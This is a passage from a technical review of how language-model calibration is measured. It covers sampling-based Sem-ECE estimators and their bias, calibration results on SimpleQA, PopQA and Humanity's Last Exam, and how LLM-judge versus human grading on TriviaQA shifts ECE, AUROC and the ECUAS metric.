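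The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues compares the model's leading answer with an answer drawn from the data. If a question has several correct answers, that comparison doesn't measure correctness. Suppose people who recommend a headache drug write "ibuprofen" 60% of the time, "acetaminophen" 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. A model that reproduces these frequencies has a confidence of 0.6 in ibuprofen. A reference answer drawn from the same text will be ibuprofen 60% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated by that comparison. But a marker who accepts every correct answer will always accept ibuprofen, so the model will look underconfident by 0.4.

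Both results follow from the same probabilities. The model is calibrated to what people write, so the probability it gives an answer equals the chance that the answer is right only when exactly one of the answers people write is correct. The $c/k$ formula gives the shortfall when the correct answers have equal shares. Common misconceptions have the opposite effect, because a model that closely matches the text can still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

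A single temperature can't fix this. Lowering it to 0.5 would raise the confidence in ibuprofen from 0.60 to 0.78, which is closer to the truth. But it would also raise a calibrated 0.60 to 0.69 on a question with one correct answer and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A temperature above 1, like nearly all those that Lamb and colleagues fitted, would lower the confidence in ibuprofen, which is already too low.

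Neither study tests this case. Nakkiran and colleagues count only the class that matches the reference answer as correct, and neither they nor Lamb and colleagues vary the number of correct answers. TriviaQA's aliases usually name the same thing, so results on it tell us little about questions with several answers. Natural Questions is more likely to be affected, since AmbigQA found that more than half of the dataset's questions are ambiguous. If the reference list omits a valid answer, the probability on that answer counts as error in the fit, which may raise the temperature to reduce it. This might help explain why all three models needed higher temperatures on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, though they also got many more questions wrong on Natural Questions.

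## Measuring calibration from samples: the Sem-ECE estimators

Suppose three sampled answers to a question are "insulin", "insulin" and "glucagon". The majority answer is "insulin", with an agreement of 0.67. But the same three samples are used both to pick that answer and to score it, so if "insulin" came up more often by chance, it was more likely to be picked and its score was also too high. With few samples, the resulting error can be as large as the miscalibration researchers want to measure.

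*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that built MACE) analyses this error and proposes a way to reduce it. Its framework, Sem-ECE, samples many answers to each question and uses an LLM judge to sort them into classes by meaning. The confidence is the share of samples in the chosen class, and ECE compares it with accuracy.

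### What the samples estimate

Both versions of Sem-ECE estimate the probability of the model's most likely meaning, the same quantity that the calibration theory for meanings uses:

$$c^{\star} = \max_k \pi_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of meaning class $k$.

Wang and colleagues call $c^{\star}$ "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity". It is 1 even for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Correctness is assessed only when a grader compares the chosen answer with the reference, and repeated errors then appear in the ECE as overconfidence. Sem-ECE can therefore reveal that a model often repeats errors on a set of questions, but it can't identify wrong answers to new questions that have no reference.

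### Choosing and scoring with different samples

The first estimator, Sem₁, is the ordinary agreement of the majority answer. The second, Sem₂, chooses the majority answer from one batch of samples and measures its share in a fresh batch. If $\hat{\pi}_N(k)$ is the share of class $k$ in the first batch and $\hat{\pi}_E(k)$ its share in the fresh one, then

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k), \qquad \hat{c}_1 = \hat{\pi}_N(\hat{z}), \qquad \hat{c}_2 = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z})$$

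Take a model with two equally likely meanings and draw three samples. All three agree a quarter of the time, which gives the winner a share of 1. Otherwise they split two to one, and the winner's share is 2/3. The expected share is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.75$$

although the winner's true probability is 0.5. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the value most. Fresh samples remove it. Whichever meaning won, its expected share in the second batch is 0.5.

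Sem₂ has an error in the other direction when the meanings are not equally likely, because the first batch sometimes picks the less likely one.

| True probabilities | Average Sem₁ | Average Sem₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

*Calculated for three samples that choose the answer and, for Sem₂, three fresh ones that score it.*

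With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely meaning is the most common among three samples 35% of the time, which lowers the average of Sem₂ to 0.53. This lower average is an error only if we want to estimate $c^{\star}$. A user wants the confidence of the returned answer, and when that answer has the less likely meaning, fresh samples correctly give it an average confidence of 0.4. If the model's probabilities matched its chances of being right, the returned answers would be right 53% of the time. Sem₂ would match this on average, while Sem₁ would make the model look overconfident by 23 percentage points.

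An estimator that is correct on average can still give a high ECE. In the case of two equally likely meanings, suppose each is right half the time. A meaning's share of three fresh samples can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and accuracy is 50% at each of these values. Averaging the gaps between share and accuracy gives an ECE of 0.25, the same as with Sem₁, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. More samples reduce this scatter, but an ECE computed from only a handful is unreliable with either estimator.

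### When the two estimators part

The gap depends on how close the contest is between the two most likely meanings. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between their probabilities, $p$ the sum, and $n$ the number of samples that choose the answer. Wang and colleagues express the lead in units of sampling noise:

$$m = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{p/n}}$$

For close contests, they derive the approximate errors

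$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_1] - c^{\star} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\,\bigl[\varphi(m) - m\,\Phi(-m)\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_2] - c^{\star} \approx -\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\;m\,\Phi(-m)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(-m)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $-m$. Subtracting one from the other leaves a simple formula for the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_1 - \hat{c}_2] \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\;\varphi(m)$$

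With 25 samples, the gap is about 0.08 for two equally likely meanings and 0.05 for meanings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $m$ is 4 and the gap is less than 0.0001. Both estimators converge on $c^{\star}$ as the number of samples grows, if one meaning is more likely than all the others.

Sem₁ is sometimes closer to $c^{\star}$ than Sem₂. In the 0.6 case, with 25 samples, Sem₁ averages about 0.62 and Sem₂ about 0.57. Sem₂ is closer only when $m$ is below about 0.61, which for these 25 samples means a lead of less than 0.12.

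Wang and colleagues propose the gap as a sign that a question is hard. A large gap means that two batches of samples could easily have different leading classes, which rarely happens when a model knows the only correct answer. But the gap is large whenever the leading classes are nearly tied, whatever the reason. A model that always wrongly answers "glucagon" to "Which hormone lowers blood sugar?" has a gap of zero. A model that divides its answers evenly between "insulin" and "glucagon" on "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?" has a large gap, even though both answers are correct. The gap also adds little to a comparison of the counts of the two leading classes.

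Wang and colleagues also show theoretically that Sem₂ gives a lower ECE than Sem₁ on close contests if the model is overconfident. This is because Sem₂ is lower on average, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence brings it closer to its accuracy. If the model were underconfident, Sem₂ would give the higher ECE. A lower ECE is therefore not evidence of a better estimator. They acknowledge that at moderate values of $m$, Sem₂'s ECE is lower than Sem₁'s but further from the ECE that the true probabilities would give.

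### Tests on five commercial models

Wang and colleagues tested five commercial models available in the first half of 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, from PopQA, which asks about relatively obscure people and things, and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. They drew 50 answers per question, and GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into classes. Sem₁ uses all 50. Sem₂ uses 25 to choose the answer and the other 25 to score it, and averages over ten random splits.

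To measure verbalized confidence, the researchers required a percentage in each reply and averaged the 50 percentages. The average includes replies whose answer differed from the majority answer. The researchers counted a reply without a readable percentage as 100% confident, which raises the ECE of an overconfident model.

| Questions and model | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | ECE, Sem₁ | ECE, Sem₂ |
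|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| SimpleQA, Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| SimpleQA, Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| HLE, GPT-5.4 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| HLE, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
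| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| HLE, Grok 4.20 | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| HLE, Mistral Large | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| PopQA, GPT-5.4 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| PopQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| PopQA, Grok 4.20 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
| PopQA, Mistral Large | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

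*Most rows cover about 2,000 questions or more. Claude's cover only 1,486 on HLE and 499 on PopQA.*

None of these models is well calibrated by any of the three measures, since the lowest ECE in the table is 0.172. Claude's majority answers on SimpleQA had a mean agreement of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. The difference, 0.353, equals the ECE, so overconfidence accounts for nearly all of the calibration error.

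The results on HLE show many repeated errors. Mistral Large answered 5% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. If it was overconfident throughout, as Claude was on SimpleQA, its leading answer took about 74% of the samples on average. Some of this agreement may come from the format, since 24% of HLE's 2,500 questions are multiple choice and leave little room for different answers. Wang and colleagues used up to 2,128 questions, but only about 1,900 ask for a short answer, so they must have included some multiple-choice ones.

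Sem₂, which uses fresh samples, had the lower ECE in all 15 rows, as the theory predicts for overconfident models, but only by 0.006 to 0.020. The difference was larger, about 0.05 for most combinations of model and question set, on questions where the shares of the two leading classes differed by less than 0.14. Near the theory's boundaries between narrow and clear leads, the formula predicted the difference to within 11 to 27%. This comparison is loose because it assumes that the answer is chosen from 50 samples, while Sem₂ used only 25 to choose it.

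Sem₂ has a lower ECE than verbalized confidence in 12 of the 15 rows. The exceptions are Mistral Large on PopQA, where the difference is only 0.001, and Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA, where verbalized confidence is better by 0.142 and 0.113. In those two Claude rows, the model's answers agreed with each other far more often than they were right, and its stated confidence was evidently lower than that level of agreement.

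Wang and colleagues argue that Sem-ECE is useful even in these cases, because anyone relying on verbalized confidence alone has no outside reference for detecting miscalibration. But the graded answers are that reference, and the ECE of verbalized confidence uses them too. That ECE evaluates the confidence a model reports, while Sem-ECE evaluates the consistency of its answers. Claude's results show that a model can do much better on the first measure.

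All the Sem-ECE figures depend on how GPT-5.4, itself one of the five models tested, sorted the answers into classes. Wang and colleagues report no check of this sorting, whereas the first study of semantic entropy compared its entailment model with hand labels. If GPT-5.4 splits paraphrases into separate classes, agreement falls, which lowers ECE for an overconfident model and makes it look better calibrated. Merging different answers would usually have the opposite effect. Errors in marking answers as correct or incorrect also distort ECE, but correcting for them is a separate problem.

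### How Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration

HLE has a calibration measure of its own, and it uses stated confidence. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The model gives one answer to each question, with a confidence from 0% to 100%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model, judges whether the answer matches the reference. The reported score is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error,

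$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

The RMS error resembles ECE, but squaring gives large gaps more weight. If two bins of equal size have gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, ECE is 0.30 and the RMS error is 0.36. The RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins.

| Model | Accuracy on HLE (%) | RMS calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
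| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 34.4 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 |

The first three rows are from the benchmark's own paper. The others are Scale AI's figures, taken from the May 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, except the Claude Opus 4.6 row, which is from a February version. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, carries an update from September 2026. The most accurate entry there has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The lowest calibration error on the page is 20%, for an entry with an accuracy of 46.5%.

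Calibration on HLE has improved a great deal since GPT-4o, but accuracy alone doesn't determine it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro differ by two points in accuracy and by 13 points in calibration error. In figures Scale AI published in April 2025, OpenAI's o1 had an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, while its successor o3 had an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 20%. Calibration error fell from 83% to 34%. About three quarters of the narrowing between average confidence and accuracy came from lower stated confidence, and the rest from higher accuracy.

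HLE's question selection also makes models look overconfident. HLE tested more than 70,000 submissions on the leading models of the time and sent only the questions those models failed, about 13,000, to human review. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 200 wrong. If we keep only those 200, its accuracy on them is zero while its confidence is still 0.8. This selection affects the models used as filters most, and later models to the extent that they make the same errors. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o may therefore be because newer models weren't used to select the questions.

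Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. The article *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the reference answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Scale Labs now points researchers to HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected version of the benchmark.

Related models scored much lower on HLE in the experiments by Wang and colleagues than on the leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 20.5% in their tests but 34.4% on the leaderboard with thinking switched on. GPT-5.4 had 10.1% in their tests, while the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% on the leaderboard. The models they tested probably did little reasoning before answering, and their version of Grok was explicitly non-reasoning. Longer reasoning can change how well agreement matches accuracy, so their calibration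 figures may not hold for the same products when they reason at length.

A model can have a low calibration error on HLE and still give many wrong answers. If it guessed at every question, was right 5% of the time and always stated a confidence of 5%, its calibration error would be zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that the HLE calibration metric covers only the probability a model assigns to an answer after giving it, while the main score gives no credit for "I don't know".

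### Several correct meanings again

Sem-ECE allows more than one class to be correct, but its confidence covers only the chosen class. Suppose a model answers a set of questions like "Which hormone helps to regulate blood sugar?" and divides its answers to each evenly between two correct meanings. Every answer is right, so accuracy is 1. With a total of 50 samples per question, Sem₁ averages 0.56 and Sem₂ 0.50, which gives ECEs of about 0.44 and 0.50. The model looks badly underconfident, and Sem₂ has the higher ECE even though it was designed to reduce bias.

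This underconfidence can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a bin with confidence 0.5 contains 50 questions with one correct answer and 50 with several, and the model gets 20% of the first group right and 80% of the second. Accuracy in the bin is 50%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence differs from accuracy by 0.3 in each group. Calculating ECE separately for each number of correct answers, as the MACE benchmark allows, would reveal both errors.

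HLE requires questions with specific, unambiguous answers, so the problem should be rare there. When it occurs, it lowers the measured confidence, so it can't explain the overconfidence that Wang and colleagues found.

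## Human and machine grading compared on TriviaQA

Calculating ECE requires a grader to decide which answers are correct, and for free-form answers the grader is usually an LLM judge. Grading the same answers both automatically and by hand can show how much the choice of grader matters. In May 2026, the researchers who developed ECUAS, a family of metrics for systems that return an answer with a confidence, checked answers to 455 TriviaQA questions by hand. They did so because their early experiments had shown that automatic grades on TriviaQA were often wrong.

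### Two sets of grades

They tested seven models: Qwen3.5 in two sizes (4B and 9B), GLM-4.6V-Flash, Ministral 3 8B and three models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and asked for only the answer.

Each model had three confidence scores. Answer probability is the probability of the whole string the model wrote, and P(True) is the probability the model gives that the same string is correct. For verbalized confidence, the model wrote both an answer and a probability in reply to a different prompt, so some of its answers differ from those used for the other two scores.

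In automatic grading, a program first searched each reply for the accepted answers and marked the reply correct if it contained one. If it contained none, Gemini 3 Flash gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply was equivalent to any accepted answer.

Before the human grading, the researchers removed questions with confusing typos, questions whose answers had changed over time and questions with nonsensical or offensive reference answers. They report 450 questions before this filter and 455 after it, so one figure must be a misprint. On 256 of the 455 questions, every system's reply matched a reference answer, and the researchers accepted these replies without review. They graded the replies to the other 199 by hand.

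The filter probably makes the judge look better than it would on the full dataset, because it removes the questions on which the reference is least reliable. With the 256 questions skipped, the human grades also can't be used to identify replies that contain the right name but are still wrong. Such replies should be rare when models give only a short answer.

The judge and the people also had different tasks. The judge compared a reply with the reference, while the people decided whether the reply was correct. The researchers don't say how many disagreements arose because the reference omitted a valid answer, but another audit suggests that such omissions cause some. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one author checked GPT-5.4's grades on 100 TriviaQA questions and disagreed with five, all because the reference was incomplete.

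### The judge was too strict with every model

In the next table, the first number in each cell comes from the automatic grades and the second from the human ones.

| Model | Error rate | ECE, answer probability | ECE, P(True) | ECE, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.336 → 0.303 | 0.188 → 0.221 | 0.185 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.258 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.277 → 0.251 | 0.138 → 0.164 | 0.136 → 0.109 | 0.230 → 0.203 |
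| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.064 → 0.094 | 0.185 → 0.209 | 0.169 → 0.131 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.369 → 0.237 | 0.174 → 0.306 | 0.188 → 0.063 | 0.135 → 0.159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.138 → 0.119 | 0.049 → 0.043 | 0.109 → 0.089 | 0.088 → 0.068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.086 → 0.064 | 0.062 → 0.066 | 0.075 → 0.053 | 0.064 → 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.075 → 0.044 | 0.151 → 0.182 | 0.084 → 0.053 | 0.052 → 0.016 |

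*The error rate is for the answers behind the first two scores. For verbalized confidence it differs slightly, except with Ministral.*

Qwen3.5 4B made 153 errors by the automatic grades and 138 by the human grades, so automatic grading marked at least 15 correct answers as wrong, about a tenth of the supposed errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the count falls from 34 to 20, so at least 14 of the 34 supposed errors were correct answers. As expected, faulty grades make up a larger share of the supposed errors when the model makes fewer real ones.

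Ministral is the outlier, with a net 60 answers moving from wrong to right. The net change was only about 37 when the prompt also asked for a probability, yet the error rates based on human grades were almost the same for both prompts (0.237 and 0.231). The wording or format of Ministral's replies probably affected the automatic grading, though the researchers don't explain the difference.

Except for Ministral, the grading here is not unusually inaccurate. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to grade TriviaQA because Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that it agreed with human graders on 97% of 336 questions. The 3% disagreement is about as large as the gap between the two error rates for Qwen3.5 4B.

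String matching was much stricter than human grading. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, graded five systems' answers to 1,938 TriviaQA questions by hand. ChatGPT-4 was 90.2% accurate by their grades and 82.1% by string matching, and the other four systems' accuracy was 7 to 8 points lower by string matching. Because the drops were similar, the five systems ranked in the same order under both methods. A grader that is equally strict with every system can therefore rank them correctly by accuracy, but this doesn't hold for ECE.

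### Why ECE moves by the same amount

Answer probability and P(True) have nearly the same ECE for Qwen3.5 4B under automatic grading, at 0.188 and 0.185. Under human grading, P(True) is much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.152 against 0.221 for answer probability. Only the grades differ between the two comparisons; the answers and confidences are the same. Switching from automatic to human grades raises the ECE of answer probability by 0.033 and lowers that of P(True) by 0.033, the same amount by which the error rate changes.

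The formula for ECE explains this if a score errs in the same direction throughout. Let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy and $\bar c$ the average confidence. When confidence is too low in every bin, each gap is accuracy minus confidence, and the weighted gaps add up to the difference between the averages. When confidence is too high in every bin, the sign is reversed:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \begin{cases} \bar a - \bar c & \text{if confidence is too low in every bin} \\ \bar c - \bar a & \text{if confidence is too high in every bin} \end{cases}$$

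A grader can change the mean accuracy $\bar a$ but not the mean confidence $\bar c$. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.50 and another gives every answer 0.85, so their true ECEs are 0.20 and 0.15. If the grader marks three correct answers wrong, accuracy drops to 0.67 and the ECEs become 0.17 and 0.18, so the first method appears better calibrated even though it is worse.

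The paper doesn't report average confidence, but we can calculate it from the published figures using the formula. If the explanation is right, the automatic and human grades should give the same average.

| Model and score | Average confidence, from automatic grades | Average confidence, from human grades |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, answer probability | 0.664 − 0.188 = 0.476 | 0.697 − 0.221 = 0.476 |
| 4B, P(True) | 0.664 + 0.185 = 0.849 | 0.697 + 0.152 = 0.849 |
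| 4B, verbalized | 0.666 + 0.284 = 0.950 | 0.692 + 0.258 = 0.950 |
| 9B, answer probability | 0.723 − 0.138 = 0.585 | 0.749 − 0.164 = 0.585 |
| 9B, P(True) | 0.723 + 0.136 = 0.859 | 0.749 + 0.109 = 0.858 |
| 9B, verbalized | 0.727 + 0.230 = 0.957 | 0.754 + 0.203 = 0.957 |

*Accuracy minus ECE for answer probability, and accuracy plus ECE for the other two scores.*

They agree to within 0.001 for both Qwen models. Answer probability is too low, as we would expect, because it covers only one wording of each answer. Across all seven models, the change in ECE matches the change in error rate to within 0.001 in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and score. This is an inference from summary figures, because the same match would appear if only the bins in which grades changed erred in one direction, and the paper doesn't show the bins.

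The six exceptions probably have a mix of overconfident and underconfident bins, or bins that switch from one to the other when the grades change. With Ministral's verbalized confidence, the error rate fell by 0.081 but ECE rose by only 0.024. If a bin is overconfident by 0.03 and its accuracy rises by 0.08, it becomes underconfident by 0.05, so its gap grows by only 0.02.

A strict grader therefore makes underconfident methods look better calibrated and overconfident ones look worse, and a lenient grader does the reverse. When the judge agrees with people on 97% of answers, the ECE of each method can be off by up to 0.03, and the difference between two methods by up to 0.06. Many published comparisons rank methods by smaller differences.

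The ECUAS paper did not test agreement among samples, but the arithmetic applies to any confidence score. Agreement is often too high for tuned models on trivia, so a strict grader would exaggerate its calibration error. Corrections that lower confidence, such as a higher sampling temperature, would also look more effective than they are. On questions with six correct answers, agreement is too low, so a strict grader would make it look better calibrated than it is.

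This argument holds however confident the model was in the answers wrongly marked incorrect, as long as their bins are all overconfident or all underconfident. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) criticise ECE because it weights a gap the same at every confidence level. Overconfidence of 0.05 counts as much at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95, although at 0.95 it means that errors are twice as common as the confidence implies.

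### Changes in AUROC and in the best method

AUROC has no such simple relation to accuracy, because it depends on which answers the grader gets wrong. When the grader marks a correct answer wrong, AUROC falls most if the model's confidence in that answer was high, because the answer then counts as an error ranked above many correct answers.

| Model | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, verbalized |
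|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.908 → 0.922 | 0.845 → 0.877 | 0.722 → 0.744 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.911 → 0.923 | 0.871 → 0.889 | 0.755 → 0.756 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.907 → 0.924 | 0.451 → 0.432 | 0.777 → 0.790 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.864 → 0.880 | 0.807 → 0.895 | 0.651 → 0.658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.875 → 0.891 | 0.820 → 0.881 | 0.791 → 0.853 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.827 → 0.855 | 0.741 → 0.813 | 0.699 → 0.743 |
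| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.687 → 0.729 | 0.597 → 0.700 | 0.686 → 0.780 |

*Automatic grades first, then human grades.*

Human grading raised AUROC in 20 of the 21 cases. The exception was P(True) with GLM, which ranked answers worse than chance under both sets of grades. The largest gains were for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where so many of the answers that machine grading marked wrong were correct.

P(True) gained more than answer probability did with every model except GLM. A possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that unusual wording lowers an answer's probability and also makes it less likely to match the reference. The judge would then wrongly reject answers that already had a low probability, which would do little harm to the AUROC of answer probability. P(True) could correctly give those same answers a high score, and the judge's mistakes would then lower its AUROC.

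The best of the three scores for a given model is usually the same under human and machine grading. By ECE, it changes for two of the seven models, Ministral and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by AUROC it changes for Ministral and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers write that the ranking of systems differs greatly between the two sets of grades for every metric, which is too strong as a description of which score is best for each model. For Qwen3.5 4B, P(True) has the lowest ECE under both graders, and only its lead changes, from 0.003 to 0.069.

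Their claim better fits another ranking metric, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). AURC averages the error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. By AURC, the best score changes for five models, though several of the differences are tiny.

P(True)'s lead of 0.069 on Qwen3.5 4B is also less certain than it looks. With 455 questions, the standard error of accuracy is about 0.02. By the same arithmetic as before, an accuracy 0.02 too high by chance would widen the gap between the two scores by about 0.04. This affects any claim about which score is better in general, but not the comparison of graders, because they marked the same answers.

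The result also doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, the AUROC of P(True) was between 0.49 and 0.55 for all seven models, which is close to chance. Four of the models are small, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, and the Gemini models date from 2025. A newer judge might also make fewer mistakes, but it could accept correct answers missing from the reference only if its instructions allowed it to.

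### A metric based on decisions

ECUAS starts from a user who must accept or reject each answer. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right one costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs a fixed amount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A user who trusts the confidence $c$ should accept when the expected cost of an error, $1-c$, is no more than $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ depends on the application, ECUAS combines the costs over all its possible values, and a parameter $n$ sets how much each value counts. With $n = 0$, which the researchers recommend when errors are dangerous, and a large number of possible answers, the cost of one answer is

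$$C_0 = \begin{cases} 1-c & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ (1-c) - \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1.2 at a confidence of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99. As $n$ grows, confidence matters less and the metric approaches the ordinary error rate. The researchers prefer ECUAS to AUROC and AURC, which can't penalise a system whose confidences are all far too high. A user who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would accept too many of such a system's answers. ECUAS also scores the answers and the confidences together, so a system can't score well by attaching good confidences to poor answers.

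This severity makes the metric sensitive to the grader. For verbalized confidence with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the metric fell from 0.465 with the automatic grades to 0.185 with the human ones, which moved that combination from fifth place to first among the 21. A net of only about 16 answers changed from wrong to right. The fall implies that $-\log(1-c)$ averages about 8 over those answers, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.9997. Many of the stated confidences were presumably 1, which the calculation has to cap to keep the metric finite.

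The metric that Martin-Maroto and colleagues propose in place of ECE has the same weakness. They prove that ECE can be close to zero even when a few errors carry extreme confidence, so their calibrated size ratio weights each error by how surprising it is:

$$\mathrm{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1-c_i}$$

The expected value is 1 for a calibrated system, and higher values suggest overconfidence. But if one of 455 answers is correct and has a confidence of 0.999, and a judge mistakenly marks it as wrong, that answer alone adds 2.2 to the value.

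## How grading errors distort measured calibration, and how to correct them

The judge in the TriviaQA regrading erred mostly by rejecting correct answers. Graders can also accept wrong answers, and the proportion of each error depends on the grading method.

### From matching strings to asking a judge

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference answer. Word-overlap measures are more forgiving. ROUGE-L, which Kuhn and colleagues used in the first study of semantic entropy, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If this sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $r$, the usual version of the score is

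$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{r}$$

Researchers choose a threshold, and any answer that scores above it counts as correct.

LLM judges came later. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the graders used in 14 studies of uncertainty from 2020 to 2025. The five that used an LLM judge all date from 2024. Each kind of grader makes different mistakes.

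| Grader | Reference | Answer | Grade | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | insulin | It is insulin | wrong | right |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | insulin | The hormone that lowers blood sugar is insulin | wrong (0.22) | right |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | human herpesvirus 4 | human herpesvirus 6 | right (0.67) | wrong |
| BLEU above 0.5 | insulin | insulin | wrong (0) | right |
| LLM judge that may only compare with the reference | glucagon | cortisol | wrong | right |

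*Constructed examples. The question in the last row is "Which hormone raises blood sugar?"*

The surprising result in the BLEU row reflects a fault that Ielanskyi and colleagues found in the standard implementation. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words, and the program returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the question sets they examined have only one or two words, so even a perfect answer can score zero.

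*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic graders with human graders on 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Each answer received four human verdicts. A judge based on Qwen2.5-72B agreed best with the humans, along with AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text is consistent with another. For word-overlap graders, agreement depended heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as correct, and the best threshold differed between question sets.

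The annotators were told to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. The result therefore shows that judges compare texts well, but not how often they reject a correct answer that the reference omits.

### Which answer to grade, and what the judge may use

Two studies that use the same model, questions and judge can still get different accuracies if they grade different answers from the model. In MACE, Wang and colleagues graded the greedy answer. Farquhar and colleagues graded one sample drawn at a low temperature, and Nakkiran and colleagues graded the majority answer.

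The confidence and the grade must belong to the same answer. In the earlier temperature example, "glucagon" had one wording with probability 0.4 and "insulin" had three with 0.2 each. If the right answer is "insulin", greedy decoding gives the wrong answer, while the majority answer is right, with an agreement of 0.6. A study that measures the agreement of the majority answer but grades the greedy one would record an error at confidence 0.6, although the model gave the wrong answer only 40% of the time.

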